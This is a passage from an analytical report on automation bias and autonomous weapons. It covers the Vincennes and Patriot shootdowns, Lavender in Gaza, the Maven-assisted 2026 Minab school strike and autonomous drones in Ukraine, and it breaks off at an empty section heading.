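Fogarty traced one of those low altitudes, a recollection of 7,800 feet, to the wreck's actual height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck. The public also heard about the false descent. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the airliner had been diving and was outside its air corridor.

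Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's position, course, speed, altitude and IFF code, all of which were consistent with an airliner. It did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, although some writers say that it "correctly identified" it. The crew made the identifications shown on the screens. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever promoted Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, and that people still had to make that judgement.

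The four large screens showed the false F-14 label but could not show a live altitude, which appeared on the small readouts at the consoles. One screen showed the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre, although it was well inside the corridor. The tapes recorded the system's data, but not what Rogers and his two closest advisers had called up on their consoles.

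The senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because a fighter could still attack from 13,000 feet. The aircraft was also flying towards the ship and had not answered warnings. All three considered the decision to fire reasonable given what Rogers had been told. He had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes, while also directing the gun battle.

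The captain of another American ship, USS *Sides*, judged that the same aircraft was no threat. Two of his crew thought it was a civilian flight, and at least one read its altitude as rising. But the airliner was not heading for the *Sides*, so its crew could assess the aircraft under less pressure.

Fogarty suspected that the petty officer who reported the descent had become convinced that he was watching an F-14 and had unconsciously made the data fit. This differs from algorithm aversion, because Aegis offered no advice about the aircraft's identity and the officer beside Rogers overlooked the altitude reading rather than rejecting it. The first mistake was over-reliance, because the crew believed an electronic code without establishing which aircraft had sent it.

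### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. They find that organisations can use the same technology differently depending on their doctrine, training and certification, and that choices in each of these areas can build in automation bias.

The accidents illustrate the difference in doctrine. In the 2003 war, Patriot operators supervised a largely automatic procedure, and on the night the Tornado was shot down, a crew cut off from headquarters decided on its own to fire. On the *Vincennes*, Rogers asked his superior's permission to engage, and the missiles could not launch until he turned a key. One of the ship's close-in guns was in automatic mode, but its "hold fire" setting was on.

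The captain of an Aegis ship decides when the system may fire by itself. A Patriot battery has two modes. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, calls them semi-automatic and automatic in a 2017 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank. The public summaries of the 2003 accidents leave out who could switch a battery between the two modes.

Training is harder to compare. The Army's board of inquiry called for re-examining how much expertise Patriot operators need. But a unit that trained on new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006 completed the exercises without meeting its performance objectives, according to the US Army Research Laboratory. In its 2013 assessment of a later test, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, wrote that the training "remains inadequate" for complex engagements.

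Neither the crew of the *Vincennes* nor the Patriot crews had been prepared well enough for harmless aircraft that look dangerous. The *Vincennes* had the highest readiness rating, but it left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two exercises designed for the region. One officer in its air-defence team had not finished qualifying for his post. Fogarty recommended practising with target drones that imitated airliners. Fifteen years later, the British board criticised Patriot training for neglecting false alarms.

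Keeping people closely involved has not prevented further mistakes on Aegis ships. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another, hours after its strike group first attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that both aviators in the downed jet ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a summary of the 2024 study, cautions that accidents can happen even when an organisation reduces automation bias.

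A handful of accidents is too few to establish which service's approach is safer. Nobody has published how often each type of crew correctly overruled or followed its system, and the *Vincennes* shootdown killed far more people partly because an airliner carries more people than a fighter. The accidents show that people have died both because crews believed a wrong output and because they overlooked correct data. An instruction to question the software might have saved the Tornado, but the *Vincennes* crew needed to pay more attention to their data. Telling them to trust the system would not have been enough, because they had already trusted the misleading IFF code.

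Better design would have helped in both cases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that opacity and brittleness (a tendency to fail in unfamiliar conditions) are design problems, not operator problems. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns to argue that flawed software development contributes to military accidents. It also discusses the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John McCain* and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

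Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft. These changes would have made both errors on the *Vincennes* less likely. But the officer beside Rogers already had access to the correct altitude, so the design does not fully explain why he missed it.

### Why this record may flatter newer systems

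Because Patriot runs largely on written rules, the British board could identify the criteria that had led it to classify a Tornado as a missile and call for narrower ones. If a machine-learning classifier had made the same mistake, investigators might have found by experiment that it misclassified aircraft in steep descents, but they would have had no written criterion to tighten. Its developers would have needed to retrain it with more examples of descending aircraft, then check that it had not become worse at recognising real missiles.

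The older systems also have an easier task, because few objects in the sky move like a ballistic missile, whereas a combatant in a city may look and move like a civilian. Decades of experience with Patriot and Aegis therefore provide little evidence about how reliably software will identify combatants.

Even Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 covers only nine targets, which the Defense Science Board described as relatively slow. Unlike the Scuds of the 1991 Gulf War, they did not break up in flight. The board expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and enemy aircraft attacking at the same time.

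Air-defence mistakes are also unusually hard to overlook. Air forces and airlines notice when a Tornado or an airliner goes missing, so investigators can trace the loss to the battery or ship that fired. After a strike on a wrongly identified house, the people who know who was inside may be dead or have no way to reach the staff who approved the strike. A targeting system can therefore appear to have a better record than Patriot simply because fewer of its errors are discovered.

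## What happened when AI set the pace of targeting in Gaza and Iran?

Outsiders rarely learn about a targeting staff's mistakes, but people involved in two recent campaigns have described some. From October 2023, the Israeli military used software in Gaza that produced targets much faster than its analysts could. Several officers said anonymously that they had hardly checked the results. The military disputes this. In February 2026, the US military used Maven to prepare more than 1,000 strikes on Iran for a single day. One of them destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab. Officials have since told reporters how the school passed through the targeting cycle, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

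### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military reportedly used one system to recommend people as targets and another, *Gospel* (Habsora in Hebrew), to recommend buildings and other structures. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the 2021 war Gospel produced 100 in one day. Israel attacked about half of those.

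The Israeli military wrote on its website in November 2023 that it aimed for a complete match between Gospel's recommendation and a person's own identification. Frequent agreement would prove little unless the analysts made their identifications before they saw the recommendation.

*Lavender* reportedly nominated people as targets. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, citing six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the software had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a known member. It then looked for those characteristics in the rest of Gaza's population and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100. Officers chose the score above which a person became a target, so the length of the list depended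 on their choice. At one point the list contained about 37,000 names.

According to Abraham's sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct, and the military then authorised wide use of the list about two weeks into the war. From then on, officers did not have to examine why the software had chosen someone. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and contributed only a "stamp of approval". Officers mainly made sure the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings.

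At 20 seconds each, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of those names were wrong. Checking that the target is a man catches the error if a fighter's phone now belongs to his sister, but not if it belongs to his brother. Abraham's sources also mentioned men who shared a fighter's name, and police and rescue workers whose communications resembled a fighter's. More time alone would not have revealed many of these errors.

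The Israeli military denied the account in a statement that The Guardian published in full. It said it does not use AI to identify fighters or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups by their similarity to known ones, and also said that people made the decisions. The lecture shows that the military had used this method before the war, but not how carefully officers checked the results during it. A rule requiring an independent examination does not show that either, because tired officers with long lists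 may not follow it.

### How much error the commanders accepted

If Abraham's sources are right, commanders knew about one name in ten was wrong and used the list anyway. Later reporting suggests they also accepted many more bystander deaths than in earlier wars. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day but said its forces had continued to obey the law.

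These two tolerances make each other worse. If an officer approves a strike on a wrongly identified man and accepts 20 deaths around him, the strike can kill 21 civilians and no fighter.

The Times also found that staff often estimated how many people were in a building from phone use in the wider neighbourhood, without watching the building. Suppose 40 people normally live in a block of flats and three quarters of the neighbourhood's phones have left the area. The method gives an estimate of 10 people in the block, but there may be 60 if the remaining residents have taken in relatives from elsewhere. The officer who approves the strike sees a number below his limit and has no reason to question it.

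No outside investigator has tested Lavender or published the sample that reportedly showed it was 90 per cent accurate. That figure depends on whom the checkers counted as a member of an armed group. Abraham's sources said the training data had included some civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted such workers as correct identifications, and more than 10 per cent of the people on the list would have been civilians.

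No one has published how many people on the list Israel attacked, or how many officers reviewed targets in 20 seconds each and how long they kept up that pace. The testimony of six officers is good evidence that such brief reviews took place, but because they could describe only what happened around them, it is weak evidence of how common the reviews were across the military.

### A thousand targets in a day

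The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The total included some 2,000 command posts and similar targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used Maven to generate and rank its targets. The New Indian Express paraphrased its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying that AI helped his staff process information quickly but that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Nobody has produced evidence against this, but an officer can have final authority over a strike without knowing what the building being hit is.

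Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds per target, but that is the pace of the strikes, not the time anyone had to review each target. The military had prepared many of the targets earlier, and several people can review different targets at once. For example, if a staff had four days to finalise 1,000 targets and ran ten review desks around the clock, reviewers would have almost an hour for each target. With two desks, they would have less than 12 minutes. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took.

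*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report that appeared in the Los Angeles Times, gives the most detailed account of the preparations. Bloomberg reporters interviewed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how well they suited an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in several minutes with Maven.

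According to the officials, staff saved hours on the target lists but had less time to check and finalise the targets, because the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault in the last days of February. The New Indian Express adds that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, so staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days.

The United States chose when to attack Iran, unlike an air-defence crew, which has to respond whenever a missile arrives. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets differs from responding to an attack without time to plan. Planners had a military reason to strike many targets at once, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces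 could respond. But a building that had stood for years would still have been there the next day, and the planners could have left out any target that nobody had recently checked.

### How the Minab school became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("good tree") school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the site was converted and fenced off more than a decade before the attack. Satellite images show that the walls and entrances separating the school from the base were complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

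Some pupils were children of Guard officers who worked at the base next door, and others came from local families. Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. The Associated Press also places the school within the base's outer walls, but behind its own fence.

The American military's main intelligence database, which informs targeting, still listed the site as a Guard facility. Bloomberg reports that an analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 and recorded them in another system that was not connected to the database. An American official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years before the strike, but that the people who prepared targets never learned of it.

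An analyst who read "school" in that note would presumably have removed the building from the list, but one who read only that it had new walls might have left it there. According to The Decoder, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has also been late in moving from the military's older intelligence database, MIDB, to its successor, MARS, both of which it oversees.

As the war approached, Central Command gave high priority to the Guard's navy, which defends the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, still under its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officers at Central Command then used outdated DIA data to produce the strike coordinates, as The New York Times (2026) reported from the preliminary inquiry.

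It is less clear what the officers thought they were attacking. The Washington Post (2026) reported that officials may have mistaken the school for an arms depot, and one person familiar with the strike recalled some initial confusion about why the school was on the list.

The site then went through the usual reviews, which have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and the crews who launch the weapons. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the military classification remained high throughout. If each reviewer relied on the same database entry, their agreement added little evidence, as in the invented case of the clinic in a former barracks.

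The Pentagon once had specialists who might have looked beyond the record. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent such deaths. The teams mapped where civilians lived and worked, estimated how many would be near a target and proposed less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut several of these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

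Nobody from the civilian-protection teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. It is uncertain whether one would have revealed the school.

If it takes one person ten minutes to check a recent satellite image of a target, ten people can check 1,000 targets in about two eight-hour shifts, while one person needs about 21 shifts. Before the cuts, the team would therefore have had time for this basic check, if it had recent images and commanders asked for the check.

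Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped its work updating the no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date when he worked there, so the problem predated the cuts.

Some people at Central Command believed that Maven would warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials who described this to Bloomberg did not know where the belief came from. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises.

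On the morning of 28 February, a Saturday and a school day in Iran, teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to collect their children. Some children were still waiting when the missiles hit. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. The Associated Press found that several weapons hit at least five buildings in the compound, but could not determine how many hit the school.

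### The number of dead and the responsibility for the strike

Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156 in April, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a teacher's unborn child, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. A United Nations (UN) fact-finding mission also counted at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Iranian state media settled on 168. Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives the highest figure, at least 175.

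In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the early figures because only the Iranian government had confirmed them. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, has since spent months checking open sources and identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. It puts the total between 157 and 168. The Associated Press reports these findings alongside its own reconstruction.

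The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. The physical evidence points to an American strike. ProPublica reported that Bellingcat, an open-source investigations group, had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting next to the school. Iran is not known to have Tomahawks. Bloomberg's sources say some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that American forces were responsible.

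The UN mission, a panel of independent experts chaired by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain, concluded in a September 2026 report that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the base next door. It found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike and another American attack, in Lamerd, were war crimes. Central Command denies that it carried out the Lamerd attack.

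The White House rejected the report, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the UN Human Rights Council, which commissioned the report. The State Department's response does not address the finding about the point of impact, which agrees with the Pentagon's preliminary conclusion that the school was hit because of a targeting mistake.

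### Did bad data or reliance on AI cause the strike?

American officials have given different accounts of whether AI was a cause. According to Gizmodo, anonymous officials told The New York Times in March that AI was an "unlikely" cause and that human error was more probable. Six months later, the officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had been one of several causes. The later account is also anonymous, but it deserves more weight because officials knew more by then.

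The two statements could both be true. The officials in September were describing how people behaved when they used the software. No public evidence supports what many people suspected in March, that an AI model had picked out the school by itself, perhaps by misreading an image.

The first argument for blaming bad data is that the classification was wrong for years before Maven became central to American targeting. A staff working with paper maps could have copied the error just as easily. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners working without AI had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military agency. Several reviews missed the mistake because the planners' databases gave the embassy's former address.

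Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault in Minab. The company has an interest in saying so, but its claim is narrow. If Maven accurately displayed an incorrect record, it worked as its makers intended, as did the Patriot software that classified a Tornado as a missile. But the officers who used Maven may still have relied on it too much.

Whether reliance on AI is to blame depends on whether staff would otherwise have checked for old records themselves. People who think the software looks for old records have less reason to do so. If staff at Central Command skipped the check because they thought Maven did it, they lost a safeguard even though Maven made no mistake. This would be an unusual form of automation bias, because Maven apparently could not have alerted them. Palantir has since added an alert function, and a person familiar with the work says it has already found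 some anomalies.

Speed may also have mattered indirectly, because Maven helped planners assemble a very large opening attack. With slower tools, they might have proposed fewer targets for the first day and left out the Minab site. But the Guard's navy was a high priority, so the site could have been on a shorter list too.

The satellite images suggest that the database alone does not explain the mistake. According to NDTV, The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. Imagery that old would date from 2019 and should have shown the walls, which were complete by 2017, and probably the playground visible in 2018. Either the officials' imagery was older than reported, or it showed signs of a school that the reviewers did not recognise.

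Recent commercial images would have shown the same signs, and looking at one takes minutes. Lack of time alone is therefore a weak explanation for missing the school, unless each reviewer had only a few minutes for everything. It seems more likely that nobody thought a fresh look was necessary. Reviewers may have thought this because they were highly confident in the database, believed Maven was checking, or felt pressure from superiors to finish the list.

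On the public evidence, the error began with the outdated record and went uncaught because there was no independent check. Reliance on Maven probably contributed, since people close to the inquiry say it did and the mechanism is plausible, but how much is unknown. The officials have not described a specific case of a reviewer skipping a check because of Maven.

### What the unpublished evidence could settle

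The Pentagon could narrow the dispute with records it should already have. Software of this kind normally logs who opened an entry, when they opened it, and which images or documents they viewed. Investigators have also interviewed service members involved in the strike. The table lists questions that these records and interviews could answer.

| Question | Answer that would point to bad data and process | Answer that would point to reliance on AI at speed |
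|---|---|---|
| Could reviewers open a recent image of the site? | No, they had only old ones | Yes, but they relied on Maven's entry |
| Who was supposed to look for outdated records? | A person, who looked and found nothing | Staff left it to Maven |
| How did the site get onto the first-day list? | Planners picked it from the database themselves | Maven ranked it highly and planners accepted the ranking |
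| How long did each reviewer spend on it? | As long as in slower campaigns | Much less than in slower campaigns |
| How common were such errors in targets that staff prepared without Maven? | About as common | Much rarer |

The last comparison would be the most informative but the hardest to make. If one target in 1,000 had an error of this kind, investigators would need to recheck many thousands of targets from both groups to see a difference. They would also have to compare similar targets, since a city building changes use more often than a radar station. The logs for the Minab site alone would be much easier to examine, and they could at least show whether anybody opened a current image.

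Reports conflict on how far the inquiry has progressed. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead it. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had for months failed to launch the final phase, according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which covers the same CNN report, describes the delayed part as an intelligence review. But Bloomberg's sources said in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. Both accounts could be right if investigators had finished the interviews but not the intelligence review. In that case, the Pentagon might still lack a full explanation of why the old record survived.

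More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Hegseth on 12 March what part Maven had played in identifying the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the inquiry continued. In September, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, citing the strike and the cuts to civilian protection.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the report on the Iran school strike until after the midterm elections of 3 November. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by keeping the inquiry open, and an official said in October that it was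 continuing. The Senate's draft also included language meant to force the report's release.

No official explanation of the strike came before the elections. The Pentagon had still not named the causes by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic. By then, Trump was considering new attacks on Iran.

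## Why let a weapon strike without approval, and what can people still control?

People approved the strike on the Minab school, but their approval did not protect anyone inside. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, questions what such reviewers contribute. A reviewer who repeats the software's work cancels much of the time it saved, but there is little point in having one who doesn't. Some ministers and officers conclude that an armed force must at least be able to attack without a reviewer.

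### The case for delegation

Better engineering cannot remove the time a person takes to approve a strike. Sensors and software can cut the time for finding and identifying a target almost to nothing, but if a person then takes ten seconds to decide, the attack takes at least ten seconds. An enemy who lets machines decide avoids that delay. The Cipher Brief article draws its figures from computer security, where the race to act faster is further along. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025 and to a day in 2026. A defender who waits for a person to review every repair may now act too late. The article applies this argument only to a limited class of military decisions and does not call for a rush to full autonomy in lethal ones.

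Jamming is another reason to let a drone strike without approval. A pilot usually flies an attack drone by radio, which carries the camera picture to her and her commands back. If a jammer blocks these signals with noise, the drone can finish its attack only if its own software can steer it to a target. A drone that needs no pilot also doesn't expose one to attack. Pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, according to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

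Swarms can also contain more drones than the operators can judge in time. Suppose 40 drones will reach a base in 90 seconds and an operator needs 15 seconds to judge each one. Each operator can judge six in time, so the base needs seven operators already at their screens. Against 400 drones, it needs 67. The attacker can probably buy drones faster than the base can train people. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* argues that hypersonic missiles, jamming and swarms are forcing people out of moment-to-moment decisions, although nobody has chosen this.

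Some experts Kramer cites also make a moral argument that weapons should be required to have AI. An artillery shell lands where its path takes it, even if a bus has just stopped there, whereas a weapon with a camera might recognise the bus and turn away. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission in 2014 that doubted whether autonomous weapons could safely tell civilians from combatants. He told The Guardian in 2026 that he had changed his mind, partly because war had become so fast. He now believes software can assess what a drone operator assesses, such as whether the target is legitimate and whether civilians would die. People would write the rules and stay on the loop as supervisors.

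### What the British debate was about

Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, said in May 2026 that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to remove the human "when required", because its adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". The Financial Times reported in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that ministers were re-examining whether humans should always choose the targets.

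Britain's written policy was already looser than that. The 2022 document requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but it does not say that a person must choose each target. In 2024 the government told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but it defined them as weapons that operate without such involvement or outside human responsibility. A drone that picks its own targets could therefore comply with the policy if officials decided that the person who launched it had been involved enough. The campaign group Drone Wars calls the wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness" in *Killing By Code*.

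Carns could therefore say that his remarks were consistent with the policy. He pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Britain also operates Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, cites an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defences.

Officials disagreed about how far to extend this, and to which targets. In February the government had begun reviewing its rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, told Parliament that human involvement must remain in weapons that detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. Meanwhile, Britain plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need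 Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). In August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data.

Carns is probably right that some adversaries won't wait for a human, but they won't necessarily fight better. A force that attacks without checking gains speed and may lose accuracy. Its enemy can exploit that with decoys, since a force that fires at them faster runs out of missiles sooner. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, cites open accounts of large Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew one side's strikes away from the real threats. That side reportedly lost around half its forces. The accounts give few details, and Talbert treats them with caution.

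### Which attacks depend on seconds

Missile defence is the clearest case for delegation. The operator on the invented warship had seconds at most to decide. Even people who want more human judgement elsewhere accept this. Talbert would let machines act faster than people against missiles and swarms. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues strongly for human decisions in ground combat but thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. Even there, a weapon can encounter something its programmers did not expect, as happened with the Tornado over Kuwait.

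A commander facing a swarm can approve fire against the whole group with a single decision, rather than judge drones one at a time or leave everything to the machine. This takes seconds instead of minutes, but she would not separately assess a friendly aircraft flying near the swarm.

Jamming usually cuts the pilot's link to a drone only near the end of an attack. If a drone flies at 25 metres a second and loses its link 500 metres from the target, it has 20 seconds left to fly. The pilot can select a vehicle before the link fails and let the software track it and steer the drone, so a person still chooses the target. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect. The case for letting a drone choose its own target because of jamming is strong only if the target is out of the pilot's view when the link fails, or if the drone flies too far to have a link at all.

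In a planned strike on a building, by contrast, removing human approval may save little time. Suppose a cruise missile takes an hour to reach its target and an officer spends ten minutes checking the target before launch. Removing her check shortens the attack from 70 minutes to 60. The Cipher Brief article says machines work orders of magnitude faster than people, which may be true of the decision, but the attack as a whole doesn't speed up by nearly that much.

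The number of attacks is a better argument for speed than the length of each one, because human review could limit how many attacks a force makes. In Iran, it need not have done so after the first day. American forces hit about 340 targets a day over 38 days. With ten review desks staffed around the clock, reviewers could have spent 42 minutes on each target. At that rate, the supply of aircraft and missiles is likely to limit a campaign before review does.

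Moving targets fall between these cases. A rocket launcher may fire, pack up and drive off within five minutes. A reviewer with half a minute could still look at the picture but do little else. The case for delegation depends on how quickly the crew can strike and on what else might be standing where the launcher was.

### Ukrainian and Russian drones that finish an attack alone

The war in Ukraine has tested most of these arguments because both armies constantly jam each other's drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of The New York Times's reporting, reports that both have used machine vision at scale only for the final stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. The software locks on to the target and steers the drone towards it if the link to the operator fails. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) reports that drones on both sides sometimes complete the last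 seconds of an attack by themselves.

Other drones appear to find targets as well as strike them. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian model, looks for and strikes 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times. Ukraine has also tested weapons in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The New York Times that these weapons had attacked fuel stores and military equipment and that no civilian had died. Nobody outside the Ukrainian military appears to have checked this claim, which he has an obvious interest in making.

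The earliest reported deaths date from about mid-2024. A Ukrainian manufacturer says ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), relaying a New Scientist report, calls this a one-off test. Two months later, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the claim as unconfirmed.

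Autonomous attacks on drones are much less contentious. Ukraine has destroyed dozens of Russian drones with AI-driven systems, according to JL's (2026) introduction to a New York Times report reposted in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*. An interceptor that mistakes a bird for a drone wastes some money. The main dangers are that an interceptor hits a crewed aircraft or that wreckage falls on someone.

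### What investigators know about the Zaporizhzhia drone

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In August, Kramer reported that drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage believe operators programmed the drone to fly to that station, and that its software was meant to choose the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank.

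The drone had no antenna for an operator's signals, and none of the roughly six drones in its group was transmitting, so a remote pilot is very unlikely. But Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone that only flies to stored coordinates needs no antenna either. Ukrainian officials also found terrain images in the drone's computer, which would let it stay on course by comparing them with the ground below. The missing antenna and the images help explain how the drone navigated, but they don't show that it chose anything.

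The most important evidence is the code, which the officials said they could read because the computer was not encrypted. They said it showed which objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If they read it correctly, the drone could choose a target by itself. Their reading has not been independently confirmed, but the hardware has. Kramer's colleagues photographed Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside two other Russian drones, which had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. A Jetson costs a few hundred dollars and has many uses, so finding one does not prove that the drone selected targets.

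Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Cole and Wilkinson go further, calling it reportedly the first such case in Ukraine involving a weapon with "no human involvement". That overstates the published account, in which people chose the station and the kind of object to hit. If the account of the code is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because it selected the final target after launch. It is less clear that this selection caused the deaths. The drone hit a wall on its way to the station, as a drone with stored coordinates could also have done, and the public account does not show whether it had picked out a tank by then.

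Local air-defence officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks. People therefore decided to attack a civilian petrol station, and requiring human approval would not have saved anybody if the same people had given it.

### When speed takes over a commander's judgement

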